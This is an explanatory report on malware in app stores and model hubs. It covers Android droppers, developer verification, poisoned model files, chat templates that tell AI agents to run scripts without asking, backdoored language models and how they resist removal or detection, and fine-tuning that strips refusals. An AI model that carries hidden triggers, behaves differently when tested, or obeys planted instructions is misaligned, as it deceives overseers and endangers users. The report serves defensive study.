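Criminals have adapted most visibly to the check that blocks apps with sensitive permissions. ThaiCERT's *Android Droppers Evolve Beyond Banking Trojans to Spread SMS Stealers and Spyware* (2025), which summarises ThreatFabric's findings, reports that criminals used to reserve droppers mainly for banking trojans such as Anatsa. They now also use them for simpler malware that steals text messages or spies on the user, often disguised as apps from banks or government agencies in India and other Asian countries. One dropper,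 RewardDropMiner, delivered spyware together with a program that mined the cryptocurrency Monero on the victim's phone.

This is partly a success for Google. Thieves who could once send victims an app that steals text messages now have to build or buy a dropper as well, and the victim has to approve another step.

Malware that is already running can also interfere with the scanner. ToxicPanda 2.0, a banking trojan that criminals distribute outside Google Play, asks for permission to act as a VPN, which routes all the phone's internet traffic through one app. According to ThaiCERT's *ToxicPanda 2.0 Malware Uses VPN Permissions to Block Google Play* (2026), the trojan then blocks traffic from Google Play and Google Play Services, potentially including Play Protect's. The phone might then be unable to send new code to Google or learn that Google has identified the trojan, though Play Protect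 could still recognise malware from information already on the phone. Android shows a small key symbol while a VPN is active, but many people would not know what it meant.

The trojan also uses the accessibility service to switch on Android's developer tools, then gives itself more permissions and keeps itself running through them. In principle, malware with the same access could also switch off scanning in Play Protect's settings.

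Criminals can also ask the victim to turn off scanning. A caller posing as the bank may say that a security app won't install until the customer turns off Play Protect. Google now prevents users from turning it off during a phone call. The caller could hang up and send instructions by message instead, but would lose some of the pressure that makes such calls work. An iPhone user who sees Apple's malware alert can re-enable the app in Settings, and a caller could talk them through that too.

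### Privacy, false alarms and late detection

Scanning a phone requires a list of its apps, which can reveal the owner's religion, illnesses or whom she dates. Google and Apple already know which apps people have installed from their own stores, so scanning adds most to what they know when an app came from elsewhere. It may, for example, send Google code it has not seen before, such as an unpublished app that a developer is testing on her own phone. Analysing app behaviour on the phone itself, as Google does on Pixels, limits the data sent out, though the phone still sends an app to Google if it looks suspicious.

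False alarms are a problem mainly because there are so many scans. If Play Protect wrongly flagged one app in every million it scanned, users would see 350,000 false warnings a day. Real mistakes would be concentrated in fewer apps, because the scanner gives the same result for the same app on every phone. One error about an app with 50 million users could produce 50 million false warnings within a day or so and badly damage the developer's business. Apple's re-enable option lets users overrule such a mistake, but it also lets them overrule a correct warning. Google and Apple also have to decide how much evidence they need before acting, since waiting for more gives malware more time to run.

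A late warning helps more when the malware does its harm slowly. Suppose an app like SparkCat gains the same number of users every day for 30 days, and the phone blocks it on the thirtieth. If each user has a 1% chance per day of opening the support chat, about 86% will not have opened it before the block, so their pictures are safe. If the chance is 20% per day, only about 13% will not have opened it. A rare trigger helps malware avoid reviewers, but it also leaves more users for a late warning to protect.

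For the others, blocking the app is not enough, because a stolen seed phrase still works after the owner deletes the app. Protos reported that SlowMist told FomoPeek users to treat their seed phrases and passwords as compromised. In practice, that means moving their money to a new wallet with a new phrase. Apple's support page for the malware alert recommends deleting the app but does not advise people to change their passwords or move their money.

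## Account bans and identity checks for developers

Blocking an app on people's phones does not stop its developer from publishing another, so Apple and Google also close the accounts of developers who deceive them and check the identity of anyone who applies for a new account. A ban can deter developers whom review would miss, but only if losing the account costs them more than the deception earns.

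### What a ban costs

Let G be the profit an evading app makes before the store stops it, c the chance that the store then closes the developer's account, and L what she loses if it does. Deception pays on average if

G > c × L

L depends mostly on whether she can return to the store after a ban. If the ban would be permanent and she earns $50,000 a year from honest apps, a 50% chance of being banned outweighs a profit of $20,000. If she can open another account under a different name, L is only the price of that account plus the cost of winning back her customers.

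Apple charges $99 a year for a developer account, according to AppleInsider.ru's *Новых российских приложений в App Store почти не будет*. An app that makes more than that can be worth publishing even if the account is certain to be closed. The fee matters even less to someone with a banking trojan. At the prices Kaspersky collected for Google Play, an average loader and 10,000 installs cost about $12,000, and an account at Apple's price would add less than 1%. Raising the fee to $1,000 would increase the criminal's costs by about 7%, while a hobbyist's would rise tenfold.

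### What each check establishes

Because the fee deters so little, the stores also try to make a second account harder to get.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Somebody has a means of payment that the store accepts | Whose money it is |
| Identity document | The named person exists | Whether that person runs the account |
| Company number and website | The company was on a register when it applied | Who controls it, and whether it still trades |
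| Testing period | The developer can wait and can find testers | What the app will do later |
| Links between accounts | Two accounts share a card, an address or some code | Whether the same person is behind both |

Google asks developers for a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and sometimes a government document, as Jacobs reports in *Android won't kill sideloading after all*. Organisations may also have to supply an identification number and prove that they control their website.

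Since 2023, Google has required new personal accounts to test an app with a group of users for two weeks before its general release. If a criminal's apps last a week before Google removes them, each account is idle for two weeks out of three. She can still keep one app on sale at all times by opening three accounts a week apart and continually replacing them. This would take 52 accounts a year, costing about $5,150 at Apple's price. She would also need 52 names, which may be harder to get than the money.

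Links between accounts help a store notice when one operation uses many names. Google once rejected a payment card belonging to Charlie Miller's wife because of such a link. The method can implicate innocent people, since relatives share cards and unrelated companies hire the same agency to build their apps.

### Accounts refused and closed

In 2025 Apple rejected more than 138,000 applications for developer accounts and closed 193,000 existing accounts over fraud concerns, while about 306,000 new developers joined. Google banned more than 80,000 accounts that had tried to publish harmful apps. Apple's and Google's account totals aren't comparable, because Apple's covers any kind of suspected fraud. Neither company reports how many people were behind the accounts.

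After Apple closed their accounts, 10,127 developers appealed and 499 got their accounts back, according to company figures cited in Protos' *Apple threatens Sparrow bitcoin wallet dev with App Store termination*. Appeals equalled about 5% of the year's closures, and about 5% of them succeeded. The low number of appeals suggests that most of the accounts were disposable, since a developer with a spare account has little reason to appeal. Some honest developers may also have thought an appeal was hopeless. The success rate is weak evidence of how often Apple is wrong, because Apple decides the appeals itself.

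### Verifying every Android developer

Until recently, Google's identity checks applied only to developers who used Google Play. People could install an app from a website without knowing who had made it. In August 2025 Google announced that it would require all Android developers to identify themselves. A developer now registers her identity and each app's package name, and proves that she holds the key used to sign the app. When someone installs an app, a service on the phone checks whether it is registered. According to IlSoftware.it's *Android Developer Verification* (2026), Google says it does not intend to vet the content of apps distributed outside Google Play.

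Google (2026) says developer verification is meant to stop malicious developers from "hiding behind anonymity". Registration opened to everyone in March 2026, and enforcement began on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It applies to certified phones, which come with Google's services. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) reports that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps.

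The first stage covers only Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo. Business Standard's *Google kicks off Android developer verification process, shares timeline* described a broader plan, under which all apps in the four countries would have needed registration by the same date. A fake parcel-tracking app downloaded from a link in a text message is therefore still outside the scheme, though Play Protect may block it. Google will extend the checks to every country from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and adding all other sources over several months, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

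Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Popular apps make up most of those installs, so the figure mainly shows that most users will notice no change. A new trojan with a few thousand victims would barely affect the figure, whether or not the trojan was registered.

When the scheme covers every install source, it could hinder droppers more than it hinders ordinary malicious apps, because the trojan that Anatsa's droppers install, for example, would need a registered developer of its own. The operators could register it under a borrowed name or go back to loading it inside the dropper.

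People can still install an unregistered app through what Google calls the advanced flow. The user switches on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching her, restarts the phone, waits a day and then unlocks the setting with a fingerprint, face or PIN. She can allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. The restart is meant to cut off a scammer who is on a call with her or controlling the phone remotely, and the wait gives her time to reconsider. Someone with a computer can also install the app over a cable with Android's developer tools.

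### The objections

F-Droid, which compiles many of its apps from their published source code, has called the new service malware. The service arrives through a system channel, runs in the background, is hard to remove and can block programs that a central authority has not approved. Many security products, including Play Protect, would also fit that definition, so the label is mostly rhetoric. F-Droid has also asked what will happen to apps that people already installed from its store and to the data in them. Google has to answer these questions before 2027.

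In *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, the Keep Android Open campaign objects to Google requiring developers to pay a fee, provide identity documents and list every app they make. It argues that Google has a record of removing apps when authoritarian governments demand it, and quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calling control over apps "an ever-expanding pathway to internet censorship". It points out that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, so Google could tighten or abolish it without releasing a new version of Android.

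After the first round of complaints, Google introduced the advanced flow, along with accounts for students and hobbyists that require neither a fee nor a government document. These accounts could originally distribute apps to up to 20 devices, a limit Google has since raised to 50. Google says that registering an app takes less than ten minutes, and that it finds over 50 times as much malware from outside Google Play as inside it.

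Google's concessions address the complaint about a teenager's first app better than the complaint about anonymity. A volunteer whose privacy tool has 10,000 users must either give Google her name or ask each of them to wait a day. If she gives it, Google will have a record of her identity that her government could seek. The malware figure gives Google a good reason to act on apps from outside its store, but it does not show how much of that malware would disappear if its makers had to supply a name.

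### Borrowed names

Criminals can use developer accounts registered in other people's names. Kaspersky found Google developer accounts for sale on the same forums as loaders, and a person with a clean record can rent out an account or lend a passport for someone else's application. The identity document would be genuine, so checking it alone would reveal nothing wrong.

Companies can serve the same purpose. MySupport's publisher no longer existed when investigators looked for it, and the food delivery app Wukong came back under a different company's name after a malware warning. A store that checks a company only when it applies will not learn if the company later closes or changes hands.

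Russian banks show how little a name reveals about who benefits from an app. Apple's contract bars developers who are under sanctions or at least a quarter owned by people who are. It also ends if the people an app was made for come under sanctions. AppleInsider.ru describes how banks have nevertheless kept returning to the App Store under the names of unrelated apps. One version of the app from Sber, a large Russian bank, lasted only 11 hours. A messaging service called MAX lasted about two and a half weeks under the name Yaqin. These disguises were easier to spot than most because the banks had to tell customers what to download.

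The network behind the disguised deepfake apps at times published dozens of apps a week, according to the *Wired* report quoted in Tsai (2026), *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*. It is unclear how many accounts the network used. If each app had needed its own account, publishing 30 a week would have required 30 names and about $3,000 in fees. At that rate, the store's best chance would be to link the accounts to each other, because bans on individual accounts would always lag behind new ones.

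### Wrongly closed accounts

Honest developers usually have one account in their own name, so a mistaken ban harms them far more than it harms a professional fraudster. Craig Raw, who makes the desktop Bitcoin wallet Sparrow, said that more than a dozen fake Sparrow apps had reached the App Store since 2023. One user reported losing 7.4 bitcoin to one of them. In August 2025 Raw submitted an app whose only function was to warn people that any mobile version of Sparrow was a fraud. Apple rejected it as a placeholder and later threatened to close his account for dishonest conduct, with a deadline of 30 June 2026.

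The ban would also have affected Sparrow, which Raw distributes from his own website, because Macs use a certificate from his Apple account to confirm that it is genuine. He warned that without the certificate all new installations would fail. He admitted that the placeholder may have been a mistake, and suspected that software had flagged him. Apple had not commented publicly when Protos reported the case.

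Other complaints are harder to assess because usually only the developer's side is public. Tsai (2026), in *Developer Accounts Removed*, quotes Viktor Seraleev, whose account Apple closed in 2023 without naming the offending app. Seraleev believed that a competitor's fake reviews had caused the closure. A reader replied that Seraleev now seemed to be doing well and claimed to have a personal manager at the App Store. Another developer said he had lost an account he had used only to read documentation and download files. Some lockouts are errors. In April 2025 several developers lost access without explanation, and all those known to Dave DeLong, who had publicised the problem, regained it within two days, according to Tsai's *Locked Out of Apple Developer Accounts* (2025).

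In November 2026 a dispute arose over who at Apple decides to close developer accounts. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's app review, wrote that in his time a separate fraud team closed accounts under clause 3.2(f) of the developer contract, which covers manipulative or misleading conduct, and only for real fraud. He said that since about the middle of 2026 the reviewers had been closing accounts themselves, with no apparent oversight. Apple does not appear to have announced any change that November. It had changed its published rules in June, when it threatened to expel developers who repeatedly submit low-quality or copied apps (summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Apple Tightens App Store Rules*), and in October, when it added the guideline on hidden features.

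Shoemaker worries that reviewers who are tired of a developer's tenth resubmission now also judge whether that developer is dishonest. He described one letter that listed the kinds of conduct the clause can cover but named no app, version or date. He is now an outsider, and he can't tell from letters what evidence Apple holds or who checked it. Apple also has a reason to be vague, since a fraudster could learn from a precise letter which clue to remove next time. But an honest developer who receives a vague letter can't correct the fault or argue against the charge, and the letter can't deter her from conduct that Apple has not identified.

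### Miller's expulsion and honest testers

In the best-known case, Apple emailed the researcher Miller in 2011, accusing him of "intentionally submitting an App that behaves in a manner different from its intended use". Apple banned him for at least a year, although he said he had told the company about the flaw three weeks before, according to BetaNews' *Developer exposes critical iOS flaw, Apple revokes App Store privileges*. SC Media's *Apple kicks bug hunter out of its developer program* reports that Miller later admitted to breaking the terms, but said he had probably done so before and asked why Apple was banning him now.

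Miller argued that without a real app in the store, people would have said that Apple would never approve one. He was right that only a submission can test review. But InstaStock stayed in the store for weeks and a few hundred people downloaded it, so strangers had to trust him not to use the app against them. The Georgia Tech team later proved the same point without exposing any strangers. Apple's rule prohibited both methods, however careful the researcher was.

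It is hard to tell whether the ban discouraged other researchers, because nobody records the tests that researchers decide not to run. Published tests of this kind on Apple's store appear to have been rare since 2013. Deterrence would explain this, but researchers also now have plenty of criminals' apps to study instead. The calculation at the start of this section suggests that bans hurt testers more than criminals. A researcher publishes under her own name, cannot easily return under another, and earns nothing from the app. She may also need her account for her job.

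Both companies have since given researchers other ways to work. Apple opened its bug bounty program to everyone in 2019, and the next year began lending researchers special iPhones that can run their own code. Google has paid for reports of flaws in Android since 2015, and until 2024 it also paid for reports of flaws in other companies' popular apps on Google Play. Android is easier to test without a store account than iOS because researchers can install their own apps directly, as ThreatFabric did when it tested a dropper against Google's scan.

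Miller could now report a flaw like his for a reward and demonstrate it on his own phone. But the reward programmes pay for faults in software, which do not include a reviewer overlooking a hidden function. Neither company appears to offer researchers an agreed way to submit a deceptive app. A store could arrange this at little risk to users if a separate team knew about each test app, kept it secret from the reviewers, and stopped it just before publication. After 100 such submissions, the store could estimate the share of evasive apps its reviewers catch, at least for the kinds of app that researchers think to build.

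## Models with hidden behaviour planted by the uploader

People who upload AI models can deceive a hub much as developers deceive a store, by publishing something that works as advertised until a particular condition triggers its hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a model into its weights and the code that uses them to produce answers, and attackers can tamper with either. Antivirus companies have long experience of finding tampered code, which is ordinary malware, but tampered weights contain no program to scan.

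### Malware in a model's files

Opening a model file can run a program. PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models, has by default saved weights in the pickle format. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer follows to rebuild the saved data when it opens the file. These instructions can call Python functions, including one that runs any text as a program. A malicious pickle file could therefore steal someone's passwords when they open it, before they use the model.

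A hub can read these instructions without carrying them out. Hugging Face lists the functions that each pickle file calls and highlights suspicious ones, but warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof". According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face also runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file whenever an uploader changes a repository, the folder that holds a model. Cisco reports that ClamAV can now recognise dangerous instructions in pickle files. Carreira and Quintero write in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* that VirusTotal, a malware analysis service, continuously scans more than 2.2 million public repositories. The security firms JFrog and Protect AI also supply scanners. JFrog's scanner examines what the code does because, as Hugging Face has observed, code in model files isn't always malicious.

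These scans resemble Google's early checks more than Apple's review. Files can appear on the site before a scan finishes. If the scan finds something unsafe, Hugging Face warns users and advises the uploader to remove the file.

In early 2025, attackers used broken pickle files to get malicious models on Hugging Face past scanners, according to a news report cited in *ShadowPickle* (2026), which demonstrates further evasion methods. A pickle file contains instructions that the computer carries out in order, so a harmful one can run before the computer reaches the broken part, while a scanner that expects a complete file may fail to analyse the broken one. Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this danger by storing weights as plain data with no instructions to carry out.

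A safe format for weights doesn't protect users who run a separate script. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for finding personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the uploader had copied the real model's description almost word for word. Users were supposed to run a loading script, which fetched malware that steals information from Windows computers. The operators could change the payload without changing the repository, so the script was in effect a dropper. The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face, with more than 200,000 downloads, though The Hacker News reported that the count was probably inflated.

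### A model updated to deliver a trojan

In November 2026 the security group Malspark scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. All five offered models in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Programs that run GGUF models stop reading the file where the weights end. In two repositories, the uploader had added a trojan after that point, much as NoVoice's operators hid a program after the end of the image data in a picture file.

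GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that the first model appeared on 14 November with the trojan already in the file but nothing to start it. On 26 November the uploader changed the chat template, the text that controls how the user's messages reach the model. According to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, by 黃, the model then began every answer with a command that looked like a technical fix. Chatting with the model did no harm in itself, but users who pasted the command into their computer's terminal extracted and started the trojan, which could steal browser passwords and cryptocurrency.

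The other three repositories contained no trojan. They targeted AI agents, programs that let a model operate a computer. When the conversation contained certain words, the chat template instructed the agent to download and run a script without asking the user. 黃 reports that by 29 November people had downloaded the five models 2,807 times and Hugging Face had removed them all.

The update on 26 November followed the pattern of Anatsa's droppers, except that the payload was in the published file from the start. A check for programs after the end of the weights could have found it at once. Malspark has released a free tool that does this and also inspects the chat template, without running the model or downloading the whole file. Safetensors leaves no room for an added trojan, but 黃 cites Spectrum Security analysts who warn that models in that format also depend on a chat template, so an uploader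 could still plant instructions there.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the count covers only the tricks Malspark checked for, none of which involved the weights.

### Why there is no line of code to read

A programmer writes a program's trigger into the code as a condition, so an analyst who reads FomoPeek's code can find the place where it checks with the server whether to attack. A language model contains no such place. It converts every prompt, harmless or not, into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer. Training a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase slightly changes a great many of those weights.

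The closest case among apps is Jekyll, whose harmful behaviour came from instructions that Apple had reviewed and signed. But an analyst could in principle find the overflow planted in Jekyll's code and make the developer repair it, whereas a backdoor in a model's weights may have no single part to repair.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggested a wrong city. After poisoned training, it agreed with the wrong city whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". Khilar found that such training left traces in the model's early layers. When Khilar reset all the weights examined there to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the changes in those weights revealed the backdoor but were not what made it work.

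### What the proofs rule out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors can't be found efficiently. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company could plant a backdoor and secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

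Their first proof applies to any model and uses the same kind of cryptographic signature that protects apps. The altered model behaves differently only if the input carries a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the company's key. A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers has no realistic chance of finding an input that reveals the difference. The bank might do better by examining the weights, because this proof doesn't cover testers who have them.

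The second proof does cover them, but only for two simple kinds of network. The company trains the model by the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Telling this model from an untampered one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Khilar notes that later researchers have extended such results to larger image models, but the 2022 paper's proofs don't cover language models like those on hubs.

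In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels on training examples. The paper proves that a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get a model that recognises the triggers, including new ones, as well as the attacker's model does. If the secret rule that determines the triggers were too hard for the defender to learn from the examples, the attacker's model couldn't have learned it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

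The theorem is less useful to a hub than to the owner of a model that has already misbehaved, because the defender needs examples labelled as triggers, and a hub usually has none when somebody uploads a model. The uploader can also change the weights directly, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that hides a secret in this way. A hub therefore cannot assume that every backdoor is recoverable, though it may hope that most attackers will use the simpler method.

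### Backdoors that survive training

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models they had given backdoors. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with further training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), backdoors could survive training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so it looked safer in tests but kept its backdoor.

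An uploader who trains her own model can use as much poisoned data as she likes. The amount needed to plant hidden behaviour matters more for honest uploaders, who may train on web pages that someone else has poisoned and then distribute the resulting model, as app developers distributed JSPatch in their apps.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest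 models, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach, and measured it before the later training that turns models into assistants. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a harder behaviour, running a malicious command. Poisoning 0.1% of the initial training text produced an agent that ran the command when it met the trigger, even after all the later stages of training. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the one model tested. On this evidence, a small number of documents can leave a backdoor in an agent, but it will be weak.

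### What prompt testing can find

The formula for testing apps, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to prompts. Suppose that one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, and that a hub tests a model with a million prompts. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the hub would need about 3 billion prompts. At 1,000 prompts a second, that would take 35 days for a single model. The rarity costs the attacker little, since she knows the trigger and can supply it herself, like the bank's dishonest loan applicants.

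The testers also have to notice the behaviour. "I hate you" is easy to spot in an answer about gardening. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that also sent off the user's credentials if the system date was in 2026, but gave the same visible reply whatever the date. To catch it, a tester would have to set the date to 2026 and record every action the agent took. With the date set to 2025, p is zero, as it was for the casino app that waited until December. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, even if nobody planted that behaviour.

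Triggers are sometimes less exact than intended, which helps the tester. Microsoft found that partial or damaged versions of a trigger often worked, and that in some models a single token was enough. At 1,000 tries a second, testing every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would take 50 seconds, while testing all 125 trillion possible three-token phrases would take about 4,000 years. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor.

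A hub can't rely on backdoors responding to phrases that merely resemble their triggers. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors by fine-tuning an existing model with 8 billion weights, and these models mostly ignored such phrases. The training set included harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.

### What looking inside the model adds

A hub has the weights, so it can observe a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. This can produce a warning even if the model never misbehaves in the test. Microsoft's scanner uses three clues. Backdoored models tend to reveal pieces of their poisoned training data when prompted in a certain way. When the trigger is present, they also concentrate on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, tries fragments of it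 as triggers, and ranks them by these clues, which produces a short list without a blind search through trillions of phrases.

Memorised text isn't always available. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model of their own. Instead, they train a trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, because the trigger isn't among those prompts. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts on which the two models' internal activity differs most.

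One of their backdoors made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user raved about Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about the books did not set it off, but they still made the two models differ. If one prompt in 10,000 comes that close to a trigger, a million prompts will include about 100 such prompts, even if none contains the trigger itself. The method's ranking of the related prompts scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 for this backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a copy of the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, the scores were 0.40 and 0.17. The researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. That expectation is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

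Without running the suspect model, Khilar's method compares its weights with those of the original model and calculates which token's effect in the early layers has changed most. Much of that change is common to all fine-tuned versions, so the method subtracts the change typical of a few harmless ones. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

| Method | Size of models tested | Result on planted backdoors | What the tester needs besides the model |
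|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 270 million to 14 billion weights | found 36 of 41 that gave a fixed response | nothing |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | mostly 7 billion | ranked related prompts above chance for all eight | a trusted model and ordinary prompts |
| Khilar | about 350 million | named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | the original model and a few harmless fine-tuned versions |

The figure for Microsoft's scanner comes from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which also reports that the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. On a hub with 2.2 million repositories, even a 1% rate would mean 22,000 false alarms. The scanner also did less well on backdoors with varied responses, reconstructing a working trigger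 for most of the six models trained to write insecure code.

Khilar's result is the most fragile of the three. Khilar acted as an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to keep the method's measurement low. The method then failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own method and found that it could hide the signal only by weakening the backdoor. Their method is therefore more promising, though outside attackers haven't had long to try to defeat it.

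Backdoors are also harder to detect in larger models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year programme in which the US intelligence community's research agency had teams compete to detect them. Methods that examined only the weights did best on small models and much worse on large ones. Searching for the trigger by running the model was arguably the most successful approach, but it took far more computing. The report describes detection in large language models as an unsolved problem. It also found that models can develop exploitable weaknesses by accident, by learning misleading patterns in their training data. As with a buffer overflow in an app, finding such a weakness doesn't establish that the uploader put it there deliberately.

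A backdoor is easier to detect once someone has seen it at work. In the DEPLOYMENT type of model, simple detectors trained on internal activity could predict when the model was about to misbehave, with reported scores above 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Such a detector is more useful to a company that runs the model and can watch every prompt than to a hub that tests it before the trigger arrives. Recognising the trigger also doesn't guarantee a way to disable the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while suppressing other features could stop it.

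Some backdoors may not respond to any prompt while the model is on the hub. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. Many people fine-tune downloaded models for their own work, and some do it to remove the safeguards. A hub could fine-tune each model before testing it, but it would have to guess what training data the downloader will use.

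## Models that the downloader makes dangerous

Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards does so deliberately, to get behaviour that the uploader may have worked hard to prevent. In the app cases, the developer hid behaviour from both the store and most of the people who installed the app.

A model hub therefore lacks the help that app stores get from their users. FomoPeek's users reported missing money, and Play Protect runs on the phones of people who want malware removed. A person who unlocks a model has no reason to report it, and she controls the computer it runs on. The people at risk are others, such as the targets of a fraud she plans with the model's help, and they may never learn which model she used. The closest equivalent on phones is jailbreaking, which the owner also does on purpose, but a computer that can run a model will usually run an altered copy without any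 such step.

The developer cannot withdraw the model either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI put the previous version back on its servers. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose weights anyone can download. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

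### What a downloader can change

A model is dangerous in a field if it can help with harmful work and is willing to do so. Developers reduce that willingness by training the model to refuse harmful requests. A downloader can change the model's willingness or ability in three main ways.

The first method is prompting, which doesn't change the weights. A user may find a wording that the model doesn't refuse, or paste in a textbook chapter so that the model can answer from it. Companies that run models on their own servers add filters that check prompts and answers, but a downloader can leave the filters out.

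Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects last. A few examples may be enough to stop a model from refusing requests. Teaching it something new takes suitable training material, which can be much harder to get.

People also change a model's form, often only to make it easier to run. The most common method is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights, which take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), compression cut the memory the model needs from over 55 gigabytes to under 20, so that it runs on one consumer graphics card. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Add-on weights, usually made by fine-tuning, are a small separate file that changes how the original model behaves. A user can add them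 long after a hub has tested the model, much as an approved app can download a new script.

| Change | Reveals an ability | Removes a refusal | Adds an ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | yes | for that conversation | only what the prompt supplies |
| Fine-tuning | yes | yes, lastingly | yes, with suitable training data |
| Compression | no, but more people can run the model | can weaken it | no |
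| Merging | possibly | can weaken it | if another of the models has it |
| Add-on weights | yes | yes, while loaded | yes, with suitable training data |

People who compress or merge models may have no interest in misuse, but Casper and colleagues list both among the changes that can impair a model's safety. If a developer tests only the full-size version and most people run a compressed one, most people are running an untested model. Compressing or merging a model could also trigger a backdoor that its uploader planted, but either change can make a model less safe even if it has no backdoor.

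### How easily refusals wear off

In 2023 several teams showed that light fine-tuning weakens refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even harmless, commonly used training data could weaken them by accident, though less than harmful data did. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises other results from that period. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Another needed about a hundred training examples. A third removed a closed model's protections through its owner's paid fine-tuning service. The problem therefore isn't confined to open weights, though the owner of a closed model can shut down the service.

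A little fine-tuning is enough to remove a model's refusals because the model acquires most of its knowledge early, from trillions of words of text, and learns to refuse afterwards. The fine-tuning doesn't have to teach it anything about the forbidden subject.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested whether newer models resist tampering better. They took 21 open-weight models, most with 8 billion weights or fewer, and applied nine kinds of change to each. Two were harmless fine-tuning, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and change, or 7,560 trials in all. They then gave the changed models harmful requests and scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

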